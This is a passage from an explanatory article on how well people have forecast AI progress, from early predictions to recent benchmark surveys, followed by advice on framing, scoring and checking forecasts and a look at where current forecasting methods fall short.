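| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates | 2050 | About 25 years early; in 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems |

RAND's 1964 panel predicted dates that were too early for machines to handle language and housework. Researchers in 2016 predicted dates that were too late for writing and mathematics, but still too early for laundry.

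Forecasters with excellent records in other subjects did no better. From 2021 to 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict AI test scores. In the first year, professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of difficult school-level problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, but superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on questions such as elections and wars, continued to underestimate progress. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was among the best calibrated.

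In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

In 2020, the median forecast among Metaculus users was that general AI would arrive around 2070. By early 2026, it was around 2033. It is too early to score either forecast, but they are about 37 years apart, so at least one must be wrong by 18 years or more.

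Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The organisers recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
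| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual sales rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
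| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five tests and were too cautious on two others. Some underestimated scores on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. Their one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may have been partly due to flaws in the test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. With about 82 of the test's 500 problems affected, a model could legitimately score only about 84%.

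The forecasters' largest error was underestimating sales. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which used an outdated figure for OpenAI. The correct starting value was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected sales only to double or triple, and even tripling the correct value gives $19.2 billion. Sales grew almost fivefold. The forecasters underestimated this growth even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. They also overestimated how much public concern about technology would rise, by a wide margin.

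People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as people who expected them later, so accuracy over one year does not yet show which group to believe about the longer term. Two people can expect the same test scores and still differ by decades on when human-level machines will arrive, because they disagree about what the tests measure.

In 2026 FRI found a similar problem with its standing panel. It said recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's median date of 2050 for AGI is too late, though how much too late is unclear. A machine can do better than expected on tests and still be less useful than its scores imply. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools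 had made them 20% faster. Coding systems have improved a great deal since, but the experiment shows why forecasters should not rely on users' impressions.

### How to make a better forecast

A forecaster should define the event so that someone else can tell whether it has happened. Relying on one company's categories is risky because the company can drop them. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could manipulate people. In April OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks, so nobody could score the question.

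A forecast should also specify whether it predicts when a machine will exist or when its effects will appear. American factories took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity. AGI could also take years to affect the economy, so a computer scientist who expects it by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay may be shorter this time because software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

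Stating probabilities makes it possible to measure errors, not just count them. The people in the 2025 survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for computer security, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and takes the average:

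(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone, but the same calculation over hundreds of questions can identify good forecasters. The American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 and found people and methods that consistently did much better than the rest.

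Most forecasters will never learn whether they were right about AGI in time to improve, so they also need to predict intermediate steps. In Steinhardt's contest, for example, the machine-learning researchers did better after a year of results. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that processes payments, or fine-tune a language model. Anyone can check these predictions soon. But skill at predicting next year's scores may not carry over to an event decades away, and no one can test whether it does until the event happens.

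A useful forecast also states whether the obstacle is hardware or ideas. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where enough work and money will solve a problem, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Managers can often predict grind quite well, but insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, have been working on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Moravec treated human-level AI mostly as grind, while McCarthy thought it needed conceptual breakthroughs before a large engineering project.

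Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* model of 2020, which Sarma and colleagues describe, at least stated its assumptions. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the brain and evolution as guides, and then how soon developers could afford it. Her median was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, largely because training efficiency had improved faster than she had assumed. Readers could see which part of the forecast had changed, which they couldn't have done if she had given only a date.

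Armstrong and colleagues suggest a similar check for trends, which is to ask whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. The economist Robin Hanson predicted another revolution from the spacing of earlier ones, such as the farming and industrial revolutions. But with a different climate or less coal in Europe, those revolutions could easily have come at other times, so their spacing may be an accident. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, does better on this test because it depended on engineers at many companies.

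Finally, forecasters should consult people who disagree with them. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the Dartmouth group's credentials made it look much more reliable than Dreyfus. Its members had built computers and programs, while he was a philosopher with no background in the field. Yet Armstrong and colleagues judged his criticisms "astoundingly prescient" and the Dartmouth proposal badly wrong. Dreyfus's 1965 paper also impressed Muehlhauser, who guesses it would have persuaded him at the time. He admits he might instead have deferred to the experts who rejected it, or might never have read it.

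Digital computers have since passed most of the limits Dreyfus set for them. Some other dissenters had weaker arguments than his. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, on the limits of formal systems, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser replies that brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too. Dissenters are worth consulting for their reasons, but their disagreement alone proves nothing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend guarding against the influence of reputation by imagining that someone quite different had made the argument, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

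### Where current methods still fail

Sarma and colleagues found few independent checks on the models behind today's forecasts. Small teams or single researchers build the most influential models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results or find errors in their code. Climate scientists, by comparison, can check their models against those of many competing groups. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten or more, and modest changes in such assumptions can move the predicted date by decades.

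The tests are not always independent of the companies whose models they measure. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Mathematicians who had written problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversation and entered it in a public ranking, but the version it released was substantially different. These cases are a reason to prefer tests that outsiders pay for and keep secret, though they do not show that progress is an illusion.

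Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore said his law became more or less self-fulfilling, because chip makers knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. A prediction that AGI will arrive soon may likewise attract money and researchers and so bring AGI closer. The companies that spend the most on AI often give the earliest dates, so their spending is poor independent evidence for those dates.

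Sarma and colleagues are most confident in the growth of computing power and investment, and in the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They have little confidence in any particular year. Even the shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters read the same news and often know one another, so many could be making the same mistake.

AI systems may soon make many of the forecasts themselves. In 2025, researchers at FRI extrapolated the trend in language models' accuracy on general forecasting questions and projected that the models would match superforecasters around late 2026. Matching them on questions about AI would be a modest achievement, because superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves.
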